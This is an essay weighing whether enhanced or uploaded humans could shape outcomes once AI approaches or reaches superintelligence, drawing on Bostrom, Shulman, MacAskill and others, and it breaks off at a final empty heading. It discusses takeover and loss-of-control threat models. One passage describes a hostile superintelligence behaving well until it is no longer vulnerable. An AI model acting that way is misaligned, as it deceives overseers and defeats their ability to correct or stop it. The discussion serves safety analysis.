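# Would human enhancement change the outcome of advanced AI development, before or after superintelligence?

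## What enhancement, uploading and superintelligence mean, and why timing matters

Human enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities well above what they would otherwise have been, by biological means, by a brain implant, or by running the person's mind as software. Since the early 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether enhanced people could influence how very capable AI systems turn out. Some expect that smarter people could make such systems safe, or at least keep some say in a world that contains them. Others answer that the decisions that matter are made before or during the building of the first such system, so enhancing people afterwards changes nothing. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because the same enhancement can matter a great deal in one decade and very little in the next.

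### The three families of enhancement

Biological enhancement works on the living brain or on the genes that build it. The branch that draws the most attention is reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children, by methods ranging from embryo selection to gene editing. A child born this way was never unenhanced, so any gain must be measured against what would have happened by default. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on the dangers of human intelligence amplification ("HIA"), includes that comparison in its definition of HIA to cover such cases.

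A brain–computer interface is a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) separate invasive interfaces, whose electrodes require surgery, from non-invasive ones, which read brain activity from outside the skull. Invasive interfaces give finer readings but carry risks such as infection and bleeding. Most work on brain–computer interfaces is medical, and people with paralysis have used them to control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs. Erler and Müller also distinguish enhancements from tools. A calculator is a tool because it gives the right product without making its owner better at arithmetic. On that view, someone who consults a chatbot is using a tool, and an implant would count as an enhancement only if it changed how the person's own mind works.

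Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it as software. A person who runs as software is called an upload. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the steps. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He also expected cruder emulations to come first, giving a distorted, "human-ish" mind. Unlike any other enhanced person, a good upload could be copied and run faster, either by its owner or by the upload itself.

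The size of an enhancement is usually measured in IQ points. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, about one in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 above 145. An IQ score therefore shows rank, so someone at 150 does not have one and a half times the ability of someone at 100, and scores become less meaningful far above the range of ordinary test-takers. *HIA and X-risk part 2* uses "strong" only for gains of some 30 or 50 points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. A gain of 30 points, or two standard deviations, would move a person from the middle of the population past roughly 98 per cent of it, whereas present methods offer a few points at most.

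### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Erler and Müller quote, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't specify what the intellect runs on, so a sufficiently altered human or upload could qualify, though in most of the debate the word refers to an AI. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi better than any human, don't qualify because they are superhuman only at board games. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, falls between such programs and superintelligence. It is an AI that roughly matches people across the full range of mental tasks.

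The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short, because designing machines is itself a mental task. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at all mental tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Work to meet that condition is now called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or humanity intend.

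A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's work rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine". In this version, an ultraintelligent person could improve people, who could then improve people further, and so on. The logic still holds, but the process is slower because each round of genetic improvement has to wait for children to grow up, while a round of software improvement can take months or less.

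### How amplified people entered the argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways that machines or enhanced humans might surpass human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that their users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

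Vinge called the contrasting approach "Intelligence Amplification" and defined it broadly to include the internet, teams of people and programs at chess tournaments, and a PhD with a good workstation, as well as implants. He thought it was very likely the easier approach, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the paper he no longer thought so. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and people have an evolved tendency toward deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

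Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the paths to superintelligence more systematically. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*, chapter summaries that the researcher Katja Grace wrote for the reading group, list five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom argued that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he accepted that this alone could be a weak form of superintelligence. He rated brain–computer interfaces poorly because they carry substantial health risks, they have to compete with eyes, ears and hands that already move information well, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. He also argued that one brain could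 not just download the contents of another, because each stores concepts in its own way.

Bostrom thought emulation and biological enhancement would advance steadily, whereas the path to AI was less clear and might include sudden jumps. Most paths would still lead to machine superintelligence, since smarter people would also be better at computer science. For the same reason, he denied in The Conversation that enhancement would let people "keep up with the machines", since it would bring forward the day when machines overtake them. He still called it perhaps the most attractive path, because more competent people would then oversee the transition. AI, the path he found hardest to predict, has since advanced much faster than biological enhancement, so the order he preferred, with enhancement first, has not come about.

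The entrepreneur Elon Musk brought the idea to a mass audience. Fortune (2017) reported that, at a summit in Dubai, he predicted a closer "merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" and proposed a fast link to the brain to keep people relevant. Musk wanted enhancement to help people keep up with machines, which Bostrom had said it could not do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want enhancement for a different purpose, which is to produce people smart enough to solve technical alignment. A footnote to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports their view that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability and should first produce smarter people, for example by uploading. The following year they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its core claim, according to AI Frontiers' summary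 (2025), is that by default the makers of superhuman AI lose control of it. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, says this use of enhancement requires governments to stop the race to superintelligence, because even people smarter than Einstein would need years or decades for the work. It calls enhancement "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) likewise says Yudkowsky sees enhancement as a main way out of catastrophe once someone has secured an unstable delay.

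*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnologists, describes humans as "pre-aligned", meaning that people already share basic values with one another. Vinge instead emphasized the violent instincts that humans have inherited. Both views can be right about different people, so it matters who receives the enhancement and under what supervision.

### Three windows

*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, framed the question as a race between human enhancement and AI. Its author guessed that people were about 15 years from being able to augment their minds and about six years from losing control of AI, with three or four years to AGI and two or three more after that. On those numbers, enhancement would arrive about nine years too late. The author said the estimates had very big error bars, and commenters argued that 15 years was far too optimistic.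 The framing is more useful than the figures, though it needs a third period between the two the author had in mind.

The window before superintelligence lasts as long as people still do or direct the work that decides what the first superintelligent system will be like. The transition begins when AI systems match people across most of that work and ends when one of them far surpasses everyone. It might take months or years, though Vinge thought it could take days. It may also happen at different times in different fields, because in any given field a person working with an AI may outperform either alone for a period, and that period will end earlier in some fields than in others. The window in which superintelligence exists follows the transition.

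Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom on embryo selection, argued in a reply to the post that the value of enhancement depends on when it is available (Shulman 2023, *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*). Enhancement could help with alignment if it were available at scale before AGI, though he doubted that much of it would be. During the transition, it would let people keep pace for "a few weeks or months" at most, because AI would keep improving while brains stayed the same, until the AI was doing nearly all the work in a human–AI pair. The value of enhancement would therefore have to come from better early decisions. Once advanced AGI exists, it could quickly develop whole brain emulation, which Shulman thought likely to be far more potent than any interface. If he is right, the most powerful kind of enhancement will become easy at about the time when the main reason for wanting it has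 lapsed.

The effect of an enhancement depends heavily on when it arrives, as an imaginary case shows. Suppose a laboratory can upload an able alignment researcher, make a hundred copies and run each at ten times human speed. If it does so ten years before the first superintelligence, the copies can do ten thousand researcher-years of work before that system's design is settled, and they can advise against building it at all. If the laboratory uploads her one year after superintelligence arrives, with the same equipment, her copies still do a thousand researcher-years of work every calendar year. But a system now exists that is, by definition, far better at nearly all of that work, and more speed does not close that gap. Vinge illustrated this with a dog's mind running very fast, which might gain no human insight from a thousand years of dog life. The alignment problem has also changed. Either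 someone has solved it, or the system pursues its own aims and may control the hardware her copies run on, if they run at all.

The strength of some familiar arguments about uploading depends on whether it happens before or after superintelligence. The objection that machines would outclass uploads is strong after superintelligence, but does not apply earlier, when uploads would have no superior machine to compete with. Our inability to scan and model a human brain well enough is a serious obstacle to uploading before superintelligence. It matters much less afterward, because a superintelligence could do the missing neuroscience. Bostrom's worry that work on emulation would spill over into brain-inspired AI, and so shorten the time available, applies only before superintelligence arrives. Whether people uploaded afterward would keep some other kind of influence, such as a vote or authority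 on what they themselves want, is a separate dispute that their inferiority as researchers does not settle.

### Two senses of "pointless"

People who call enhancement after superintelligence pointless may mean that it cannot change the outcome (whether humanity survives, how well people live, and who decides). Or they may mean that it does the enhanced person no good. Either claim can be true without the other.

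A person enhanced under an aligned superintelligence might have no effect on the course of events and still gain understanding, pleasure and a much longer life, just as someone who learns Greek at seventy may be very glad of it without changing history. Vinge's best case was of this kind, with humans becoming their own successors, though he warned that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop.

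The reverse case, effect without benefit, is clearest with uploading. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He thinks consciousness would probably carry over, and argues for this by imagining gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that behave identically. If consciousness vanished at some step, a single tiny component would have made all the difference, which is hard to believe. If it faded slowly, the person would still sincerely report full experience while losing most of it, which is also hard to believe. The remaining possibility is that consciousness stays throughout. Philosophers who hold that consciousness is essentially biological reject this conclusion, and the argument also assumes that a computer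 can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

Chalmers is much less sure that an upload would be the same person as the original. If a scan leaves the brain intact, two people exist afterwards, and it seems natural to call the biological one the original and the digital one a copy. It is then hard to see why destroying the brain would turn the copy into the original. Some philosophers reply that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, but that would make survival depend on whether someone else exists. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

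Whether the researcher's copies are conscious, or whether any of them is her, doesn't affect what they could accomplish in the ten years before superintelligence. To work on alignment, they need only her abilities and aims. If the pessimistic view of identity is right, she could be dead and her copies could still change the outcome for everyone. Embryo selection is similar in a milder way. The parents have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had, so the world gains a cleverer person without any particular person becoming cleverer.

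## The argument that enhancement after superintelligence comes too late

*We have to Upgrade* argued that AGI looked inevitable, that ordinary people would lose control of it soon afterwards, and that nobody could keep so alien a system aligned for long. Even an obedient system would give enormous power to people who are often unwise and sometimes cruel. The post concluded that humans could have a good future only by becoming superintelligent themselves. Shulman replied on 25 March 2023, disputing the remedy but not the dangers. He thought enhancement could help mainly by improving early decisions.

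### Why Shulman expected people to fall behind

His estimate that enhanced people could keep pace for only "a few weeks or months" comes from a difference in growth rates. He gave no calculation, but a simple one shows the logic. Suppose a person and an AI start level, and the AI's output doubles every T months while the person's brain stays the same. An enhancement that multiplies the person's output by k then keeps the person ahead for T × log₂(k) months. If the AI's output doubles every four months, an implant that triples a researcher's output keeps the researcher ahead for a little over six months. If it doubles every month, the lead lasts about seven weeks. Because the lead grows only with the logarithm of k, even very large enhancements add modest amounts of time. The hundred uploaded copies at ten times human speed, a thousandfold gain in labour, would stay ahead for about 40 months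 on the slower schedule and ten on the faster. Uploads could last longer than that by adding hardware of their own, but the calculation also overstates their lead because it counts the quantity of work and ignores any growing difference in quality.

Shulman argued that genetic engineering takes decades to have an effect, so it matters only if AI is slow to arrive. Much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development, which makes large gains hard to get in an adult. He thought brain–computer interfaces addressed the wrong bottleneck, because people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they can exchange data. He also saw little sense in using an interface to align an AI, because nobody should let a system they distrust read and write to their brain, and a system trying to help would understand ordinary speech very well.

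He did see one use for interfaces that is unrelated to intelligence. If a device could show whether someone was telling the truth, American and Chinese leaders could check each other's sincerity about a treaty on AGI. This is a good example of what he meant by better initial decisions. The device would only have to exist before the treaty negotiations end, and the leaders wouldn't have to keep up with a machine to benefit from it.

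*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, makes the same argument by comparing augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race a Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers would build the car first, even if they started on the horse twenty years earlier, because rebuilding a horse is much harder.

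### The four premises

These remarks suggest an argument that Shulman did not set out in full:

1. The outcome depends on a few decisions, such as what the first superintelligence aims at, who directs it and what it may do.
2. Someone takes these decisions before the system acts, or soon after.
3. Strong enhancement and uploading arrive only later, largely because superintelligence would supply the technology.
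4. By then nobody can reverse the decisions, or the system makes the remaining ones better than any enhanced person could.

If all four premises hold, enhancement after superintelligence has almost no effect on the outcome, even if the enhanced person enjoys it. The first half of premise 4 concerns lock-in, a state of the world that no later actor can undo. The second half concerns competence, and it could be true even if every decision were still open.

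A similar argument appears in the debate about how to prepare for AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a sceptic who sees no point in working now on anything except alignment. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it takes over and the other problems cease to matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. The paper rejects this reasoning because some problems arrive before aligned superintelligence does, some chances to solve them expire early, and people may still be making very important decisions afterwards. Enhancement after superintelligence would miss those early chances, but it could still matter if people are still making such decisions.

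### Whether a few early decisions settle the outcome

Premise 1 is oversimplified. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against treating the future as all or nothing. It predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade and bring a rapid series of choices that would be hard to reverse. These choices include who controls new weapons, whether a small group uses AI to seize a country, who owns resources in space, and what rights digital minds have. Even a perfect solution to alignment would leave most of them undecided.

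Several opportunities to influence the outcome would close too early for people enhanced after superintelligence to use them. A faction using moderately capable AI could seize a state before superintelligence existed. If it then controlled the superintelligence, nobody else could use the system to restore the old balance of power. Politicians and chief executives also usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in office when AI begins to improve rapidly may well remain there throughout that period.

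The paper's best example is a bargain between the United States and China. While neither knows who will reach superintelligence first, each could sensibly promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed fifth of the resources is worth more to a country than a one-in-five chance of everything, since even a fifth would be vast. Once one side has won, it no longer has any reason to sign, so even a highly skilled enhanced negotiator who arrives a year later may have nothing left to negotiate.

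It is less clear how much of the future such events would settle. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, so on his estimate most of the spread would remain in 2100. He also attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Both claims fit poorly with the idea that the first system's aims settle nearly everything. But his figure averages over futures in which nobody builds superintelligence or nothing becomes permanent. The reduction could be much larger in a future where superintelligence does arrive.

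*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary from his research group, Forethought, lists ways in which early choices could last. AGI could enforce institutions indefinitely, one power could dominate the world, and people could settle space, become immortal or design new kinds of beings. People might also become able to modify themselves in lasting ways. This last possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes late enhancement will keep the future open, because people who permanently rewrite their own values also close off a choice.

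The evidence for lock-in is thin, as some of its proponents say themselves. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky (2021) names it as one of the two weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He argues that ageing, death, population change and natural events have always unsettled societies, and that advanced technology could greatly reduce their effect. A society of digital people might then stay stable for billions of years. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has seen a society run under those conditions.

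There may also be no decisive moment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, describes people losing influence over decades. Institutions keep responding to the latest crisis, experts in long-range risk leave because other work constantly interrupts theirs, and the AI systems that govern keep the values people wrote into them even after people's moral views change. If this is right, a person uploaded a year after superintelligence would arrive near the beginning of the process, and premise 2 would be false. It would not follow that she could stop it. Reversal would not become impossible on any particular day, but it would get more expensive every year. The paper argues that an institution could in theory rebuild its lost expertise, but that no rational institution would pay for it while crises and AI systems competed for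 the money.

### Whether the technology has to come late

Two comments on *We have to Upgrade* support premise 3. One commenter thought that radical upgrades might take as little as 30 years if technology and medical rules changed very quickly, but that in nearly all the worlds where this happened, someone would already have built a superintelligence that had not killed everyone. Another argued that the brain is more complicated than an artificial neural network, so "we're already dead" by the time AI systems find a way to add even ten IQ points to alignment researchers.

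A stronger reason is that AI would speed up research unevenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the fastest progress in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress in fields that depend on long or expensive experiments, such as drug development. AI design is mostly in the fast group, while enhancement is mostly in the slow one because researchers have to test implants, scan tissue or wait for children to grow up. An AI that speeds up both fields will therefore tend to widen the gap between them.

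The argument's weak point is that enhancement might not have to wait for superintelligence. Shulman called brain emulation relatively promising to attempt with *early* AGI, and the post's list of ways to shorten the wait included an AGI that was good at science and aligned for long enough to help. A system could be good enough to complete the neuroscience of uploading and still be far short of superintelligence. Uploading would then arrive during the transition, when people may still be choosing the aims of the next system. Shulman also thought that people could improve emulations in stages until they became superintelligent minds of human origin. A difference of a year or two in timing could therefore matter most for the most powerful form of enhancement.

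### Adding up the decisions that remain

The argument is easier to test when its parts are separate quantities. The expected influence of an enhancement that becomes usable at time t is a sum over decisions d:

I(t) = Σ p(d, t) × w(d) × c(d, t)

Here p is the probability that the decision is still open, w is the decision's importance, and c is how much the enhancement changes the choice. If w is a share of 100 points, c can be how far the enhancement moves people from the choice they would otherwise have made toward the best available one, as a fraction of the full distance. c is negative if the enhancement makes the choice worse. One reply to the post pointed out that an upgraded person whose values had drifted could do as much damage as a misaligned AI.

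In this example, whose dates and probabilities are invented, superintelligence arrives in month 0. The developer settles the system's aims 18 months before that, and agrees with a government six months before the arrival on who may give the system orders. Uploading arrives in month 12. In month 18 states are due to agree on how to share power and wealth, and in month 30 the first probes are due to leave the Solar System. These dates might move earlier or later, and a hostile system would cancel the later events. The table gives the chance that each decision is still open in month 12 under three kinds of outcome.

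| Decision | Importance | Open if hostile | Open if aligned | Open if several rivals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| What the first system aims at | 50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Who directs it and what it may do | 25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| How power and wealth are shared | 15 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Whether and how to settle space | 10 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Importance still open (p × w, added up) | 100 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 37.5 |
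| Change made by uploads (c) | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Expected influence | | 0.005 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

If the same uploads were available five years before superintelligence, with every decision open and a c of 0.05, their expected influence would be 5 points. Arriving in month 12 instead eliminates more than half of that influence in the rival case and nearly all of it in the others.

The hostile and aligned columns both end in very small numbers, but for different reasons. Under a hostile system, almost nothing is still open. Under an aligned one, a fifth of the total importance is still open, but the result is small because the table assumes that uploads would hardly improve on what people choose with the system's advice. Raising c from 0.01 to 0.05 in that column increases the influence fivefold, to about 1 point. A critic who wants to defend late enhancement in an aligned world should therefore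 focus mostly on whether enhanced people would make better choices, and only a little on lock-in.

Timing has an even larger effect. Suppose early AGI delivers uploading six months before superintelligence, when the system's aims have a 0.2 chance of still being open, its chain of command has a 0.6 chance, and the other decisions are certainly open. Half of the total importance is then still open, and with a c of 0.05 the influence is 2.5 points, about twelve times the aligned figure for month 12. The eighteen-month shift accounts for the whole difference in what is open, and the rest of the increase in influence comes from the absence of a superior adviser.

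### A hostile superintelligence

The argument looks strongest if the system is hostile. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that humans could not control a superintelligence however they developed it, a claim he says "approaches a mathematical fact". The remaining questions would be whether people survived and, if so, whether their lives were good. Aguirre thinks the choice that matters is whether to build such a system at all, and that people could still stop the runaway from AGI to superintelligence if a few parties controlled AGI and felt no pressure to race. Once people have built a hostile superintelligence, an enhanced person faces a superior opponent that has reason to keep her from interfering.

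One reply to *We have to Upgrade* was that people who lost control would resort to unlimited violence rather than wait to die, and would win unless the system had already gained enough physical power to survive. This is a fair point, since superintelligence is a level of mental ability and does not by itself provide physical power. A hostile system could therefore be superintelligent and still vulnerable for a time. But it could account for this by behaving well until it was no longer vulnerable, so it seems unlikely to leave itself exposed for twelve months.

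Premise 3, that uploading comes late because superintelligence supplies the technology, is the most vulnerable to objection here, because a hostile system has no motive to supply it. People would have only the enhancements they had already developed, perhaps with help from earlier AI. If those were weak, the too-late conclusion holds even more strongly, because strong enhancement never arrives. If they were strong, enhanced people had a chance to influence the outcome before or during the transition, and the hostile system's arrival shows only that they failed to use it or ran out of time.

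### An aligned superintelligence

If the superintelligence is aligned, the argument is that it will be too competent for enhanced humans to add much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that someone searching for new drugs by hand today is useful only until AI can do the search, after which AI's contribution will far exceed theirs. The same should be true of enhanced researchers. If a superintelligence can find a cure, draft a treaty and check both, adding 40 IQ points to a human colleague will rarely improve the result.

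However, making decisions is different from finding things out, and people may keep the right to decide even after they can no longer compete. The quality of their decisions would then depend partly on them. Leaders already pick advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, and they might accept only the advice they liked from a superintelligence. They might also decide too slowly. In the paper's example, the events of the past century run ten times faster, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI advisers could help, but a human brain would still have to take in their advice. An upload running at ten times human speed would remove that bottleneck, because it would experience the 31 hours as about 13 days, roughly the length of the original crisis.

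Enhancement is still only one remedy among several. An aligned system might advise its principals to postpone the decision so that people have time to reflect first, as the paper proposes for probes to other stars. People might also hand the decision over to the system. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that future and envisions humans as an always necessary, "maximally augmented" part of every kind of decision. This aim is attractive, but if people stay necessary only because a rule requires their signature, the rule preserves their influence rather than enhancement, since an unenhanced person could also sign.

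An aligned system might also not take orders. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* wrote "Alignment is not control", meaning that a system which cares about people would protect their interests for its own reasons, whoever was nominally in charge. People could then have an excellent future while making few of the large decisions themselves.

In the aligned case, the second half of premise 4 is therefore the part most open to challenge. A superintelligence would by definition be better than any enhanced person at working out what follows from a choice, but greater intelligence alone would not necessarily make it better at deciding what people should want. Whether people would keep making such choices, and in what form, depends on institutions and on the system's aims.

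### Several rivals and no winner

There might instead be several superintelligent systems, controlled by different governments or companies or by nobody, with none able to dominate the rest. Premise 2 would then be the most open to challenge. People would have chosen each system's aims, but who directs the future would still be undecided, because nobody would be directing it yet.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson says the book mixes up two ways in which values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation, or decentralised competition in a stable universe might gradually make the fittest values the most common. Influence after a takeover is worth little, but gradual competition has no single moment of decision for a latecomer to miss. Karnofsky also allows that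 competition between societies could prevent lock-in by keeping things changing.

Even if the outcome is still open, it may be that nobody can steer it. If competition rewards the actors that expand fastest, it will do so regardless of what enhanced humans prefer. An enhanced human in this world also has to contend with several superior minds, and Shulman's growth-rate point applies to each of them.

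Latecomers are better off among rivals than under a single winner in one respect. The bargain between the United States and China was possible because neither side knew who would come out ahead. Evenly matched rivals still don't know this after superintelligence arrives, so each has something to gain from a guaranteed share. People who could understand the proposed terms, or prove their own sincerity, might help to get an agreement signed. The table therefore gives uploads a larger c in the rival case, but the rivals' own systems might negotiate well without them, and then c would fall back towards the aligned figure.

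Anyone deciding today whether late enhancement is worthwhile has to weigh all three cases. If a hostile system and an aligned one each have a 40 per cent chance, and unsettled rivals have 20 per cent, the expected influence of uploading in month 12 is about 0.46 points on the table's figures. That is a little under a tenth of the 5 points available five years before superintelligence. About four fifths of it comes from the rival case, even though that case is the least likely. Other inputs would change the total, but a forecaster who thinks one system will quickly dominate should expect much less from late enhancement than one who expects a long contest.

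### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

Enhanced people could also fall behind one another. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers a world where enhancement improves about as fast as consumer electronics. A five-year-old enhancement seems clunky, and a ten-year-old one is embarrassingly dated and may no longer work. This would only be an expensive nuisance if people could upgrade whenever they liked, but Sparrow argues that many of the most powerful enhancements allow only one attempt. When parents select or edit an embryo, the child is left with that year's technology. A neural implant may have to be put in while a young child's brain can still learn to use it, as doctors prefer with cochlear implants for children born deaf. In adults, surgery can remove or scar the tissue that a later device would need.

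Each cohort would then lead briefly before younger people with better enhancements overtook it. Sparrow suggests that people now spend 20 or 30 years at the peak of their powers relative to others, and that this might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. After that, they would never again be as well suited to positions of responsibility as those born later. Every family would still have reason to enhance its children, since unenhanced children would do even worse, yet everyone might prefer that the option did not exist. Sparrow concludes that a society could reasonably prohibit enhancements that people cannot update. He applied the argument to gene editing in *Yesterday's Child* (2019).

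This adds to the timing argument even if superintelligence is a long way off. A child whose parents choose her genes this year will be at least twenty before she does any research. Her enhancements will be as old as she is, while the AI she works on will be up to date. If important posts go to the most capable, a cohort could lose its influence before any major decision is made, so in the sum, p stays high and c falls.

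Sparrow's obsolescence argument adds nothing on lock-in, and he expressly assumes that progress does *not* lead to a singularity, the runaway in which people usually expect superintelligence to appear. He also assumes rapid progress, though only for the sake of argument, as Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019) note in their reply, *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?* He grants that if improvements took decades, obsolescence might be no worse than ordinary ageing. Uploads would escape much of the problem, since their software could be changed without cutting through scar tissue.

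People who are outclassed by a younger cohort can also still be useful. Much of Sparrow's case concerns status and competition, where one person's gain is another's loss, but solving a technical problem doesn't work that way. If a cohort with outdated enhancements finds a sound method of alignment ten years before anyone builds a superintelligence, the method works just as well after a cleverer cohort has taken their jobs.

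## How enhanced or uploaded people could still have influence after superintelligence

Enhancement could still matter after superintelligence if some important decisions remain open and enhanced people could make at least some of them as well as the superintelligence would. Several writers describe such futures, which depend either on a superintelligence that is aligned or at least mildly well disposed towards people, or on several systems that keep one another in check.

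### Leaving the largest decisions open

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think humanity should postpone its largest decisions for a period they call the long reflection. People would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spend a very long time working out what is worth aiming for before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's book *The Precipice*, which describes people as free to "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". The reference entry *Long reflection* gives proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years. Ten thousand years would be a small part of the life of a civilisation that lasts a billion years, the same share as seven hours in an eighty-year life.

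If the long reflection lasted 10,000 years, an upload who arrived a year after superintelligence would miss only one ten-thousandth of it, and she might be unusually good at such reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill says that a higher IQ, all else equal, "just seems strictly good" for this purpose. He also hopes that well-informed and perhaps "intellectually augmented" people would converge on the correct moral view if there is one. If they didn't, he would be more inclined to doubt that a correct view exists. Enhanced people would then be useful partly as evidence, because agreement among many able people with different starting values would support a moral view more strongly than a single AI system's conclusion.

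MacAskill has since widened the idea of the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) recommends aiming for an intermediate state of society from which people can steer towards a very good future, and treats the long reflection as one version of that state. The essay uses the philosopher John Rawls's notion of primary goods, which rational people want whatever their other goals. Intelligence is one of these goods, so people have a reason to want enhancement before they agree on what to use it for.

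However, AI advisers could do much of the same work. MacAskill himself would have AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create informative new experiences, while people judged what was right. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and then do it, though he would consider transferring the judgement to AI gradually. Under this division of labour, AI would do most of the tasks that benefit from a high IQ, so ordinary people with brilliant and honest advisers might judge nearly as well as enhanced people.

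How far AI advisers can replace enhanced human judges depends on an old dispute about reason and values. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could want anything, whereas Immanuel Kant held that full rationality brings morality with it. On Kant's view, a superintelligence might be a better moral judge than any enhanced person, but on Hume's, its intelligence gives it no special authority over what people should want. It could still try to predict what a person would conclude after a century of thought, but an accurate prediction might require a model so detailed that it amounted to an upload of her, in which case the uploaded person would be doing the thinking.

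Another objection to the long reflection, reported in *Long reflection*, is that people could not make themselves safe without first making large decisions about matters such as global governance, space colonisation and cognitive enhancement. If so, a society would have to decide whom to enhance, and how, before the reflection meant to guide those choices.

The researcher Lukas Gloor argues, in a passage MichaelA also reproduces, that if careful and altruistic people control the future, they have already averted most of the bad outcomes. He expects most suffering to come from futures in which such people never gain control. Better reflection therefore helps least with the worst risks, though it could still make the difference between a good future and an excellent one.

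### Understanding what one approves

People might keep their formal authority but lose the ability to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes governments in which politicians still make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards remain, but the reasoning they review is too complex for them to assess without more AI. Citizens still vote, but their votes have less and less effect on what the state does.

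Enhancement might close part of this gap. Suppose AI systems draft 3,000 pages of rules a day and a careful official can read 100. Three copies of an uploaded official, each running at ten times human speed, could read all 3,000. But extra speed wouldn't help them understand a clause that rests on an economic model too complex for any human mind to hold together. That would require a change in the quality of thought, and nobody knows how much of that an enhanced person could achieve.

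Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans. This may be easier than enhancing people to understand them. Checking a result can also be much easier than discovering it. For example, a person who could never have found a long mathematical proof can use a simple program to confirm every step. But most political choices can't be checked this way, because their merits depend on forecasts and on whose interests count. For those choices, people could refuse whatever they didn't understand, and enhancement would let them responsibly accept a wider range of proposals.

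Enhanced overseers might not make government easier for anyone else to understand. A law that only an enhanced minister understands is as obscure to an ordinary citizen as one that only a machine understands. The citizen may find the minister easier to question and remove from office, but the minister has her own ambitions. The comprehension argument is therefore stronger if enhancement is widespread than if it is confined to officials. It is also stronger when AI is modestly beyond human ability than when it is so far ahead that even enhanced people can follow only a little more of its reasoning.

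### Growing into superintelligences

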